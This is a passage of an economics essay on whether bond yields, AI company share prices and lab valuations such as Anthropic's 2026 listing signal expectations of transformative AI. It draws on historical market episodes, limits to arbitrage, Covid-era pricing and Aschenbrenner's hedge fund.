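These are the "5 to 58 percentage points" of extra growth by 2030 in the paper's abstract, but the introduction gives about 40 points for the top scenario. The 58 figure is consistent with the long-run effect. The AI sector starts at 3.1% of output, and three jumps that each multiply it by 2.69 make it about 19.5 times as large, which adds roughly 57% to GDP. That calculation assumes companies have built all the data centers they want. Elsewhere, the paper assumes they close only a third of the shortfall each year, and with that delay the extra GDP in 2030 is about 40%. The top of the range is therefore better read as 40 points by 2030 and 58 some years later.

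These figures are cumulative. Even 58% over seven years averages less than 7% a year, far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI. The observed and forecast spending supports only the moderate scenario, which adds less than one percentage point a year. The 50% chances come from an assumption of maximum uncertainty, which Wachter and Wachter defend by citing the wide range of AI forecasts.

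Their model predicts the half-point rise in the safe interest rate when risk aversion is 3 and the AI sector eventually makes up the whole economy. Under the same assumptions, the equity premium rises from 0.39% to 3.53%. The safe rate rises by almost two points if risk aversion is 1, and by less than a tenth of a point if it is 6.

The inference also depends on managers being right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers might be too optimistic, and that companies competing for a market with room for only one or two winners may together build too much. To allow for this, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump in productivity then ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This calculation still assumes that each company's spending is sensible given what it expects to win.

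Shareholders have sometimes been less convinced than managers that spending on AI is worthwhile. Storm reports that Microsoft's shares fell by 25% in the first quarter of 2026, their worst quarter since 2008, as its spending on AI rose. A manager who fears falling behind a rival may build a data center that shareholders would rather not pay for.

### The case that it is a bubble

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in April 2026 that AI investment was a bubble close to bursting. He expects AI to raise productivity only a little, because workers must check its output and fix its errors. He cites a survey in which about 80% of 6,000 firms reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity. He adds that the boom depends on heavy borrowing and on a few companies that buy from and invest in one another. Over half of Nvidia's revenue came from three customers.

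If Storm is right, high share prices and heavy spending are evidence of optimism but not of coming growth. They may not even be evidence of much optimism about AI, because an investor can buy an overpriced share hoping to resell it at a higher price.

His argument against the technology now looks weaker than his argument against the finances. He argues that AI models can't reason and fail at almost all remote work, but models have improved greatly since then. Demand has also grown. In Borri and colleagues' data, the amount of text processed through OpenRouter, whose customers pay for what they use, rose more than sixfold between March and September 2026. However, rapid growth in use doesn't guarantee profits. Competition could push prices down to cost, and investors could lose heavily on a technology that transforms the economy, as some did in earlier booms.

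On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England warned that the complexity of AI-related borrowing could spread losses from one part of the financial system to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. According to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*, share prices had fallen sharply because of doubts about AI companies' prospects, but the Bank still considered them high on some measures and heavily dependent on the profits that investors expect from AI. A central bank has reason to worry about even an unlikely crash, so the warning isn't a forecast that AI will disappoint.

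A bubble can also occur alongside a real boom. In Caballero's savings-glut model, over-optimistic investors finance equipment that stays useful after they realize their mistake.

### What the AI laboratories are worth

The large technology companies also sell advertising, groceries and office software, so their share prices only partly reflect beliefs about AI. The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic reflect those beliefs much more directly. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

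Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much revenue would justify those valuations. In his main case, investors demand a 15% return, and after ten years the company keeps 25% of its revenue as cash. Anthropic would then need annual revenue of $1.47 trillion in year ten, up from a rate of about $47 billion in May 2026. That would produce $367 billion of cash a year. If the cash then grew by 2% a year, P = D/(r − g) would give a value in year ten of

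367 × 1.02 / (0.15 − 0.02) = $2,880 billion

which is worth about $712 billion today. Roughly three quarters of Anthropic's valuation therefore comes from cash that it would earn more than ten years from now.

The required revenue depends heavily on the assumptions. If investors accept a 10% return and the company keeps 40% of its revenue, Anthropic needs only $386 billion of revenue in year ten. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI needs $347 billion, down from $1.32 trillion. The headline valuations may also be too high, because buyers in private funding rounds often receive protections that other shareholders lack, and some of them sell computing power to the laboratories.

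Anthropic's public listing replaced a privately negotiated price with one set by a much wider group of investors. The company announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to go public. On November 18, according to Anthropic (2026), it priced 980 million shares at $83 each and expected them to start trading on Nasdaq the next day. The planned range had been $70 to $78. The final price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

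At that value, Peterson's method would require annual revenue in year ten of about $2.3 trillion on the harder assumptions and about $600 billion on the easier ones. The first figure is about 7% of current US GDP. No company has ever sold that much in a year, but an economy could contain such a company without growing anywhere near 30% a year. Unless they planned to resell quickly, investors who paid $83 must expect Anthropic to be extraordinarily successful, but they don't have to expect transformative AI.

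A valuation is also an average over very different futures. Leaving aside discounting and risk, a company is worth $1.5 trillion if investors are certain it will be worth that much, or if they see a 10% chance that it will be worth $15 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing. Investors in the second case might think transformative AI quite likely but expect most of the gains to go to Anthropic's rivals or customers.

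The listing could also help test Chen's explanation for high AI share prices. In that model, part of the premium exists because ordinary investors can't buy private AI companies. When one of the largest goes public, people who fear displacement have a better way to insure against it, so they should pay less for substitutes such as Nvidia. Any effect may be small at first, because the shares on offer amounted to only about 5% of Anthropic, and investors still can't buy shares in AI companies that haven't been founded yet.

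## What share prices foresaw about earlier technologies

High prices for AI shares would be better evidence about AI if share prices had usually predicted the impact of earlier technologies well. Investors have sometimes judged a single company quickly and accurately. Their record on whole technologies is harder to assess, because economists can often explain the same rise and fall in prices as either foresight or a mistake.

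### The hydrogen bomb's fuel

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian wanted to know which metal fuelled the new American hydrogen bomb. He worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the US military, but a colleague who knew the answer refused to tell him. Newhard (2014) recounts in *The stock market speaks* that Alchian looked up which companies produced lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and asked a broker for their share prices. A lithium producer's price had risen sharply. Alchian circulated a memo naming lithium as the fuel, and RAND made him withdraw it.

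No copy of the memo survives, so Newhard repeated the exercise with share prices from old newspapers. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel on March 1, 1954. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America cost $5.125 at the end of 1953, $8.875 on the last trading day before the test and $13.125 three weeks after it. They ended 1954 at $28.75, a gain of 461% for the year. The three companies Newhard chose to represent the other metals gained 61% to 64%, and the Dow Jones index gained 43%.

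These prices don't quite match Alchian's story. He remembered the share rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before he wrote the memo in January. In Newhard's data it reached $13 only in late March, after the test. Either Alchian wrote the memo later than he remembered, or he based it on a much smaller price rise.

The secret was also partly public by January 28, 1954, when the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named the Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. The shares had already gained 34% in November, so the article can't explain the whole rise. Growing civilian demand might explain some of it. Manufacturers were using more lithium in grease and ceramics, and the company's profit for the first half of 1954 was almost double that of a year earlier. Newhard left out the other two listed producers because they made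 too many other things or only one lithium compound. Their share prices would have helped show whether investors wanted lithium in general or just this company.

According to Newhard, the share price did not jump in the days after the test because secret information spread slowly. That may be right, but secrecy could explain almost any delay, so the timing of the rise is weak evidence that investors were responding to the bomb.

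### The Challenger and Columbia disasters

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986. Thirteen minutes later, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, because there were too many sellers. The shares ended the day down almost 12%. Shares in the other three main contractors fell by 5% to 9% at first but recovered most of the loss by the close. In June a presidential commission concluded that seals in Thiokol's boosters had failed because of the cold.

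Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, argue that investors had identified Thiokol as the responsible company within the hour. Thiokol's market value fell by about $200 million that day, close to the paper's estimate of the accident's eventual cost to the company. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because $150 million of that estimate is profit the paper assumes Thiokol would have made on a later contract that it decided not to bid for.

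*efficient markets and challenger*, a 2016 post on the blog Information Transfer Economics, objects that Thiokol's shares may have fallen furthest because the company depended most on the shuttle. Maloney and Mulherin had already calculated that this dependence alone would have lowered the shares by about 4.5%, since Thiokol got about 18% of its sales from NASA, less than twice the average for the other three contractors.

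The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, provides a useful comparison. Columbia broke up on Saturday, February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth. By then Alliant owned the booster business. The table combines Maloney and Mulherin's figures with figures from an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

| Company | Role | Share of sales from NASA or the shuttle | Fall on the first trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
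| **Challenger, 1986** | | | |
| Morton Thiokol | Boosters | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| Martin Marietta | Fuel tank | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| **Columbia, 2003** | | | |
| Alliant | Boosters | 18% | 11.6% |
| Boeing | Shuttle | 4% | 1.5% |
| Lockheed Martin | Fuel tank | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Shares in Alliant, the booster maker, fell by almost the same amount after the Columbia accident in 2003, although the boosters played no part in it. Investigators traced the accident to foam that had come off Lockheed Martin's fuel tank and damaged the wing. Blaming the company whose shares fell most would therefore have been right after Challenger but wrong after Columbia. CNN/Money (2003) reported at the time that investors were worried about Alliant because it depended more on the shuttle than the other listed contractors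 did.

Dividing each fall by the company's share of sales makes the market look better. Thiokol then has the largest fall in 1986, at 0.65 points per percentage point of sales, and Lockheed Martin has the largest in 2003, at about 1.1. However, the sales figures aren't strictly comparable, and a fall of 2.9% isn't much larger than a stock might have on an ordinary bad day. Investors in 2003 also had a weekend to read the news, and investigators were already looking at the foam when trading opened.

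It is unclear how investors could have known about Thiokol so quickly. Its engineers had argued against the launch that morning, but Maloney and Mulherin found no reported trades by company insiders that day. Someone who bought the other three companies' shares as they fell and sold them at the close would have earned only about 0.5%, less than the Dow Jones index gained that day. Such a small profit doesn't fit very well with Grossman and Stiglitz's theory that profits pay for research.

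Investors may not have needed inside knowledge. The next day, the Los Angeles Times article *Space Industry Goes Into 'State of Shock'* reported early speculation that the boosters had malfunctioned. The trading halt was also a clue, because anyone could see which company's shares had no buyers. An earlier study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, makes the more cautious claim that the market singled out Thiokol within days.

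Luck is hard to rule out in either case. A random guess would pick the right metal one time in four, the right contractor one time in four, and both one time in sixteen. That would be fairly good evidence if these were the only two cases anyone had examined. But people retell these stories because prices pointed to the right answer, and nobody keeps a list of the times prices didn't.

Economists use similar reasoning to value patents. Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives a patent, and its shares rise 0.2% more than the rest of the market. That extra rise is worth $20 million. If investors had already put the chance of approval at 60%, the share price already included 60% of the patent's value. The $20 million is the remaining 40%, so the patent is worth $50 million to the company.

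A share price can easily move ten times as much on an ordinary day, so this calculation is meaningful only as an average over many patents. It also leaves out customers' gains and rivals' losses, which is a serious gap for anyone who, like Chow and colleagues, wants to treat valuable patents as news about economic growth.

### Good news that lowers share prices

Alchian and the Challenger investors had to choose from a short list of companies, but the companies that will gain most from a new technology may not be publicly traded yet.

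The US stock market was worth 113% of GDP in 1968 but only 45% in 1974, and it stayed near that level for a decade. In *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) argue that the market fell because investors expected start-ups using information technology to overtake established companies. Suppose listed companies are worth $100 billion, and investors learn that private start-ups will take half of their profits and generate an equal amount of new profit. The listed companies are now worth $50 billion and the start-ups $100 billion, so the stock market has fallen by half even though total wealth has risen by half. The market recovers only when the start-ups list their shares or are bought by listed companies.

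Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) develop the argument in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* by assuming that investors anticipated the new technology by early 1973, that established companies resisted it, and that the threat of a takeover was too weak to make them change until the mid-1980s.

Jovanovic (2000) summarizes the evidence in *Technology and the Stock Market*. Shares fell furthest in 1973 and 1974 in the industries that used information technology most. From 1974 to 1982, shares in small companies did almost four times as well as the S&P 500, perhaps because large companies were slower to adapt. Microsoft did not list its shares until 1986, and companies that had been on the major exchanges in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996.

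Jovanovic doubts the obvious rival explanation, the oil crisis of 1973. He says that industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others. He also argues that an oil shock should have hurt current earnings more than future ones, which would have raised share prices relative to output instead of lowering them.

The wider economy's stagnation is a bigger problem for the theory. In *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, Peralta-Alva finds that good news about technology can produce a fall in share prices as large as the real one, but only in a model where the economy also booms. The published version, Peralta-Alva (2007), adds the sudden slowdown in productivity growth that began at about the same time, and the model then fits the main economic trends better. If this explanation is right, some of the fall in share prices that looks like foresight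 about computers may have been a response to bad news about the rest of the economy.

The theory also requires investors to have had remarkable foresight. Intel had developed only its second computer chip by late 1972, yet investors would have had to conclude within a year or two at most that large companies would still be struggling with the technology a decade later. Even if they did, an observer could not have learned from share prices in 1974 that computers were about to transform business, because a fall caused by expensive oil or slower growth would have looked the same. Economists proposed the computer explanation only 25 years later.

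### A boom and bust without a mistake

Share prices of companies that use a new technology often rise steeply and then collapse. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show that this pattern could occur even if investors made the best possible use of what they knew, although people usually call it a bubble and blame irrational investors.

In their model, a new technology might raise or lower productivity, and nobody knows by how much. A few small companies try it while everyone else watches. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts the technology and can't switch back.

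While few companies use the technology, its failure would hurt only those companies. Investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares, so they demand little extra return for this risk. But as widespread adoption becomes likely, everyone's income comes to depend on the technology. If it then disappoints, shares in the new companies lose value just when people are poorer and need the money most. Investors therefore demand a higher return, which lowers the price of those shares.

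Good news raises expected profits and also makes adoption more likely, and these have opposing effects on the share price. The formula from the discussion of AI shares, P = D / (r − g), shows how the balance between them can change. A share that will pay a dividend of $1 next year, for example, has a price of $1 / (r − g).

| Stage | Expected growth, g | Required return, r | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
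| Small experiment | 4% | 8% | $25 |
| Promising results | 6% | 8% | $50 |
| Adoption almost certain | 7% | 11% | $25 |

The price doubles and then halves, although every piece of news about growth was good.

Investors in the model could not have profited from this rise and fall in share prices, because they didn't know whether the technology would succeed. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and on average investors earned the return they expected. The rise and fall appear only when a researcher looks back and selects the histories in which the economy adopted the technology. Economists make the same selection when they study railways or the internet, because both technologies succeeded.

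The internet boom resembles the model. The NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Its beta, the percentage by which it tended to move when the rest of the market moved by 1%, rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. Beta should rise like this as a technology's risk spreads to the whole economy. Volatility rose for both NASDAQ and older companies, and productivity growth accelerated after 2002.

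American railroads followed a similar path in the 1850s, when the length of track more than tripled. The beta of railroad shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares fell by 58% and other shares by 34%. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that investors became certain of large-scale adoption around 1857, soon after the first railroad bridge crossed the Mississippi. But a banking panic also struck that year, and the railroad data are thin. No month before 1848 has more than five usable share prices, and each beta is based on only 36 monthly returns.

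Gutierrez and Ready (2026) cast doubt on the theory itself in a reply, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran the original code and found that share prices rise and then collapse only in a simplified version, where society must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely outcome from never adopting to adopting at once, so risk jumps. If society can adopt at any time, good news brings the expected adoption date forward gradually, so risk rises slowly and prices climb until adoption.

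Pástor and Veronesi reported that the two versions behave similarly. But for the version with free timing, they showed the ratio of share prices to the companies' capital, which can fall while share prices are still rising.

Gutierrez and Ready also checked profits. The theory requires share prices to fall while news about the technology's profits is still good. But when internet shares collapsed, both actual and forecast profits were falling sharply relative to the companies' capital, which suggests that investors were correcting forecasts that had been too high. By the same test, AI shares showed no sign of the theory's late stage up to December 2025, because prices and profitability were rising together.

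Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrational investors may be part of the explanation. Their model can't explain why companies in the 1990s laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fiber that was still unused in 2009. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, many investors also lost heavily on lines that nobody needed yet or that cost too much, even though railways transformed the country.

### What investors got right and wrong

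Investors have been best at judging the direction of change. Those who bought internet shares in the late 1990s believed that the technology would make the economy more productive, and growth in output per unit of labor and capital did rise, from about 1% a year in the 1990s to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005. Yet an investor who shared this belief and bought the NASDAQ index at its peak had lost about three quarters of the money by October 2002.

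The evidence on whether share prices identify winning companies is mixed. Prices may single out the right company when there are few candidates and the event has already happened, as with the Challenger disaster. When betting on a whole technology, investors have done better at choosing a generation of companies than at choosing between its members. Jovanovic reports that American companies that listed in the 1920s, when electricity and cars were spreading, were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, far more than those from any earlier decade or from the three that followed. The shares that proved too expensive in the 1920s were mostly those of older companies. Judging investors' choices by values in 1998 is generous, though, because people who bought in 1929 first had to endure a crash and the Great Depression.

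Share prices have been a much worse guide to timing. If Greenwood and Jovanovic are right, share prices responded to computers about a decade before the companies that gained from computers reached the stock market. In the 1850s, by contrast, railroad shares were falling while the network was growing fastest. Long historical patterns don't help much either. Jovanovic suggested in June 2000 that if history repeated itself, the next major technology would arrive in 2040.

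The size of the change is also hard to infer from share prices, because investors paid for far more optical fiber than anyone used for years. Bond investors seem to have been more restrained. If Halperin is right that the thirty-year real yield of 2.75% in March 2026 was the highest in 20 or 25 years, yields were at least that high in the early 2000s. Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data, which cover those years, never exceeded 5%. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the Ramsey rule implies expected growth of 1.75% a year for a yield of 2.75%, and 4% for a yield of 5%.

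Optimism about the internet may therefore have raised real yields, but not to a level that implied explosive growth, and no such growth came. Yields in spring 2026 were no higher than in that period. Unless something else was holding them down, they are no evidence that bond investors expected more from AI than earlier investors had expected from the internet.

All of these comparisons leave out technologies that failed. Suppose ten technologies each have a 10% chance of creating companies worth $100 billion in total, and are otherwise worthless. Ignoring risk and the delay before any payoff, investors should value each at $10 billion. If one succeeds, a historian who studies only that one will conclude that investors undervalued it by a factor of ten, even though they also lost $90 billion on the other nine. Investors priced all ten correctly, but the historian would have to include the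 failures to see that.

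## Whether informed traders could correct a wrong price

Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years can try to profit from low long-term interest rates. If enough investors did so, rates would rise until the opportunity disappeared. Low rates therefore suggest either that few investors hold this belief or that something stops those who do from acting on it.

### Betting that yields will rise

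In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues proposed two ways to act on the belief. One is to sell long-term government bonds short. The trader borrows a bond, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender, profiting if the price has fallen. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already written publicly about shorting thirty-year government bonds.

Short selling bonds can pay off years before the technology arrives, because bond prices fall as soon as other investors start to expect explosive growth or extinction. In the post's model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would raise the thirty-year real yield by 6.5 percentage points. A thirty-year zero-coupon bond bought at the end of 2022, when the yield was 1.6%, would lose about 84% of its value if investors suddenly adopted that view.

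Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the Treasury market alone. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, and each percentage-point rise in yields would cut the value of those bonds by about 4%. A three-point rise would therefore cost bondholders about $2 trillion, slightly more than half of it on bonds maturing in more than ten years. But short sellers could never collect close to $1 trillion, because their own sales would push prices down long before they had sold enough bonds to make that much.

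The second proposal is to borrow for a long period at a low fixed rate and spend or donate the money now. If someone sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, a $10 loan at 0% interest costs them only $5 on average, and they should be willing to pay any rate below 100%. The trade works even if nobody else changes their mind. But few lenders will make a large unsecured loan that comes due in fifteen years, so for most people a fixed-rate mortgage is the closest substitute.

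### How a trader can be right and still lose

At a yield of 1.6%, a thirty-year zero-coupon real bond costs about 62 cents per dollar of its final payment. If the yield rises by two percentage points, the price falls to 35 cents and a short seller gains about 44% of the amount sold. If the yield falls by one percentage point, the price rises to 84 cents and the short seller loses about 35%.

The order of these movements matters. Suppose a trader sells $100 of these bonds short and puts up $30 as security. If the yield first fell by one point, she would lose $35, which is more than she put up, so her broker will close the position before the loss gets that large. The yield may later rise to 3.6%, as she predicted, but she will no longer hold the position and so won't profit from the rise.

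Professional investors have a similar problem, which economists call limits to arbitrage. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the classic account in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). The people best able to correct a wrong price mostly manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. In a simple version of the model, a fund that starts with F dollars and makes a trading loss of L dollars is left with

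F − a × L

where a is 1 if clients leave their money in the fund and more than 1 if the loss makes them withdraw some of it.

For example, a fund with $100 million sells $50 million of bonds short, and the price rises by 35%. The fund loses $17.5 million. If a is 2, clients withdraw another $17.5 million, which leaves $65 million. Buying back the bonds would now cost $67.5 million, so the bet has grown from half the size of the fund to more than the whole fund. The manager may think the bonds are more overpriced than when she sold them, but to reduce the risk she has to buy some back, which pushes their price higher.

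Waiting for the price to correct is also expensive. One reader who looked into the trade in 2023 found that borrowing shares in a fund of long-term inflation-protected Treasuries cost between 4% and 6.4% a year. A commenter on the post by Chow and colleagues wrote that the trading firm Jane Street, some of whose employees follow debates about AI, doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take several years to pay off. An employee who wanted to make this bet would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

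Yudkowsky described how the decision might look to a bond trader who has heard the case for doom. If she bets on it and is right, she will be dead. If she is wrong, she will be embarrassed and may be fired. Her only good reason to sell bonds now is that other traders might soon change their minds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this raises yields by two points within two years, and that yields otherwise stay the same. Her average gain is

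0.05 × 44% = 2.2%

which is less than the cost of borrowing for a single year. That result is the same whether AI will arrive in ten years or in fifty. Research on the date is worth her time only if it helps her predict what other traders will believe before she closes the position.

### Have investors thought about it?

Another commenter on the post suggested a simpler explanation, that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". Prices can only combine the thinking people have done, and those people need enough money to affect the price.

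Defenders of the market reading replied that it hardly matters whether traders have considered AI and dismissed it or never considered it. If transformative AI is near, both groups are missing a large profit, and people have strong incentives to look for important probabilities that others have overlooked. The arguments about AI were public and the industry was already getting a lot of attention, so an unexploited trade of this size needs an explanation.

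Limits to arbitrage can explain why professional traders with short horizons would leave a wrong price uncorrected. They don't as easily explain why wealthy people investing their own money would ignore the trade, since these investors have no clients to satisfy and can put up enough collateral to survive a temporary loss.

Ignorance is a less plausible explanation now than in January 2023. In his 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin said that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars on the belief that something like another industrial revolution was coming soon. He also took the fall in share prices after the Citrini essay as a sign that investors look far ahead. But the fall fits the critics' account at least as well, since the essay gave investors something to think about but no new facts.

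Yudkowsky's main objection would apply even if every trader had read the arguments. Prices usually move before an event because traders who bet on it early expect to be paid once everyone agrees that it happened. If AI kills everyone suddenly, those traders will never be paid. Low yields would then show only that traders don't expect most people to foresee the disaster while there is still time to profit. He compared this with the 2008 financial crisis, when some traders saw the crash coming and made fortunes but had too little money to move the wider market.

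Chow and colleagues partly anticipated Yudkowsky's objection. They argued that the market would fail to correct itself only if AI took over very suddenly and investors were bad at predicting it. If faster growth or serious accidents came first, many people would change their minds while money was still useful, and early short sellers would profit. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong for sudden extinction but much weaker for an economic boom lasting several years.

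### Spending the money first

Bond yields could also rise without any short sellers if ordinary people expected a catastrophe and saved less. But even people who take the danger seriously may have little reason to change their plans.

Suppose a woman has $5 million to spend over fifty years, savings earn no interest, and a given percentage change in spending always matters equally to her. Without any risk, she spends $100,000 a year. She then learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. Her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that if she survives.

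That is a large change in behavior, and if everyone made it, interest rates would rise sharply. But she would gain only about as much as she would from spending 3% more every year under the old plan. Someone who dislikes the thought of being poorer at seventy might reasonably keep the old plan. Low yields are therefore weaker evidence about what households believe than the theory implies, because the theory assumes that people adjust their saving even when they gain little by it.

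### Share prices and Covid-19

Critics of the market reading often cite the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when some people recognized the danger before share prices fell. Commenters on the post by Chow and colleagues reconstructed the 2020 timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early January | The Dow Jones index stops rising |
| January 26 | A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people should be worried |
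| February 6 | A Vox article quotes a warning that things will very likely get worse |
| February 20 | The Dow begins to crash |
| February 21 | For the first time, at least three countries outside China each report ten or more new cases in a day |
| About March 12 | The media and the wider public catch up |

One commenter at first thought investors had reacted too late, but changed his mind after seeing the case numbers. Investors seemed to have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading outside China, and they sold as soon as they had it. Another commenter pointed out that prices began to fall three weeks before most of the public understood the danger, and that early warnings look better in hindsight. In a forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant thought the virus was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

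However, share prices should respond to a danger well before it becomes likely. If investors had seen a 30% chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by a third, prices should already have been about 10% lower. A pause in a rising market is a much smaller reaction. Yudkowsky says that some people who saw the pandemic coming bought put options, which pay when share prices fall, and made large profits. Their purchases were evidently too small to lower prices before February 20.

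He doubts that anyone could have made money as reliably by betting on real interest rates. Share prices crashed and then recovered even more steeply, the Federal Reserve intervened, and inflation later soared. A trader who knew about the pandemic in advance could have expected turbulence, but could have predicted the direction of real yields only by guessing how governments and other investors would respond. Someone who knows when AI will arrive faces the same problem.

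Covid-19 should have been an easier case for investors than AI. Pandemics had happened before, health authorities published case counts every day, and a correct bet paid off within weeks. Investors may therefore be much slower to react to AI. But the delay in 2020 was less than four weeks, even measured from the January 26 post, so it is weak evidence that investors could misprice AI for many years.

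### How the bets have turned out

The bond trade has made money so far. The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% on March 31, 2026, the date of Halperin's interview with the Mercatus Center. Someone who sold a thirty-year zero-coupon real bond short at the first yield and bought it back at the second, when it had almost 27 years left, would have gained about 22% after inflation. That excludes interest on the proceeds and the cost of borrowing the bond. At 4% to 6.4% a year, the borrowing fee would have taken more than half of the gain. The profit doesn't show that other investors now expect AI sooner, since yields probably rose mostly for other reasons.

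Buying shares in AI companies' suppliers was far more profitable for a time. The best-known example is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner launched in July 2024, a month after publishing a 165-page essay of the same name on the coming of superintelligence. Chow and colleagues thank him in their post for discussing the interest-rate argument, yet his fund's reported positions were mostly in shares. It bought shares in memory-chip makers and data-center operators and shorted software companies.

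Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, lists the fund's returns as 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025 and 439% for 2026 up to the end of June. Money invested at the start of that period would have grown almost nineteenfold. In July 2026, AI shares fell. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, reports that four of the fund's largest holdings lost more than 35% in a month, while software shares it had sold short rose.

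The fund had also borrowed heavily. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports leverage of up to 400%. If that means $4 of shares for every dollar of the fund's own money, a 25% fall in their price would wipe out that dollar. Lenders demanded more security, and the fund had to sell Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel the shares it had bought with borrowed money, at a discount. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that shares in the fund's portfolio rose on the day the news came out. The sale is very close to what Shleifer and Vishny describe, because the fund sold when its lenders required it to, regardless of what it thought the shares were worth.

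*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter. It was still up 88.5% for the year because it had grown to 5.39 times its starting value by the end of June, but clients who joined at that point had lost almost two thirds of their money. The loss in dollars is less certain. Son reports that assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion, but Faber called it a $24 billion fund, and the $45 billion may include borrowed money.

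Aschenbrenner has not changed his forecast. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had made a new $400 million bet by early August. His November letter still predicted superintelligence in 2028.

His returns are some evidence that share prices in 2024 didn't fully reflect public arguments about AI progress. They are much weaker evidence for his timeline, because his bets depended on spending on chips and data centers, which could grow enormously without AI transforming the economy. Leverage also magnified both his gains and his losses, and one famous fund is a poor sample because people who made similar bets and failed early attract less attention.

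His choice of trade may also help explain why bond yields have stayed low. Even $45 billion is less than 0.3% of the $17 trillion of Treasuries that private investors held when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. If most people who expect rapid progress prefer AI shares, as he did, their beliefs will affect the share prices of chipmakers and data-center companies but barely affect the bond market.
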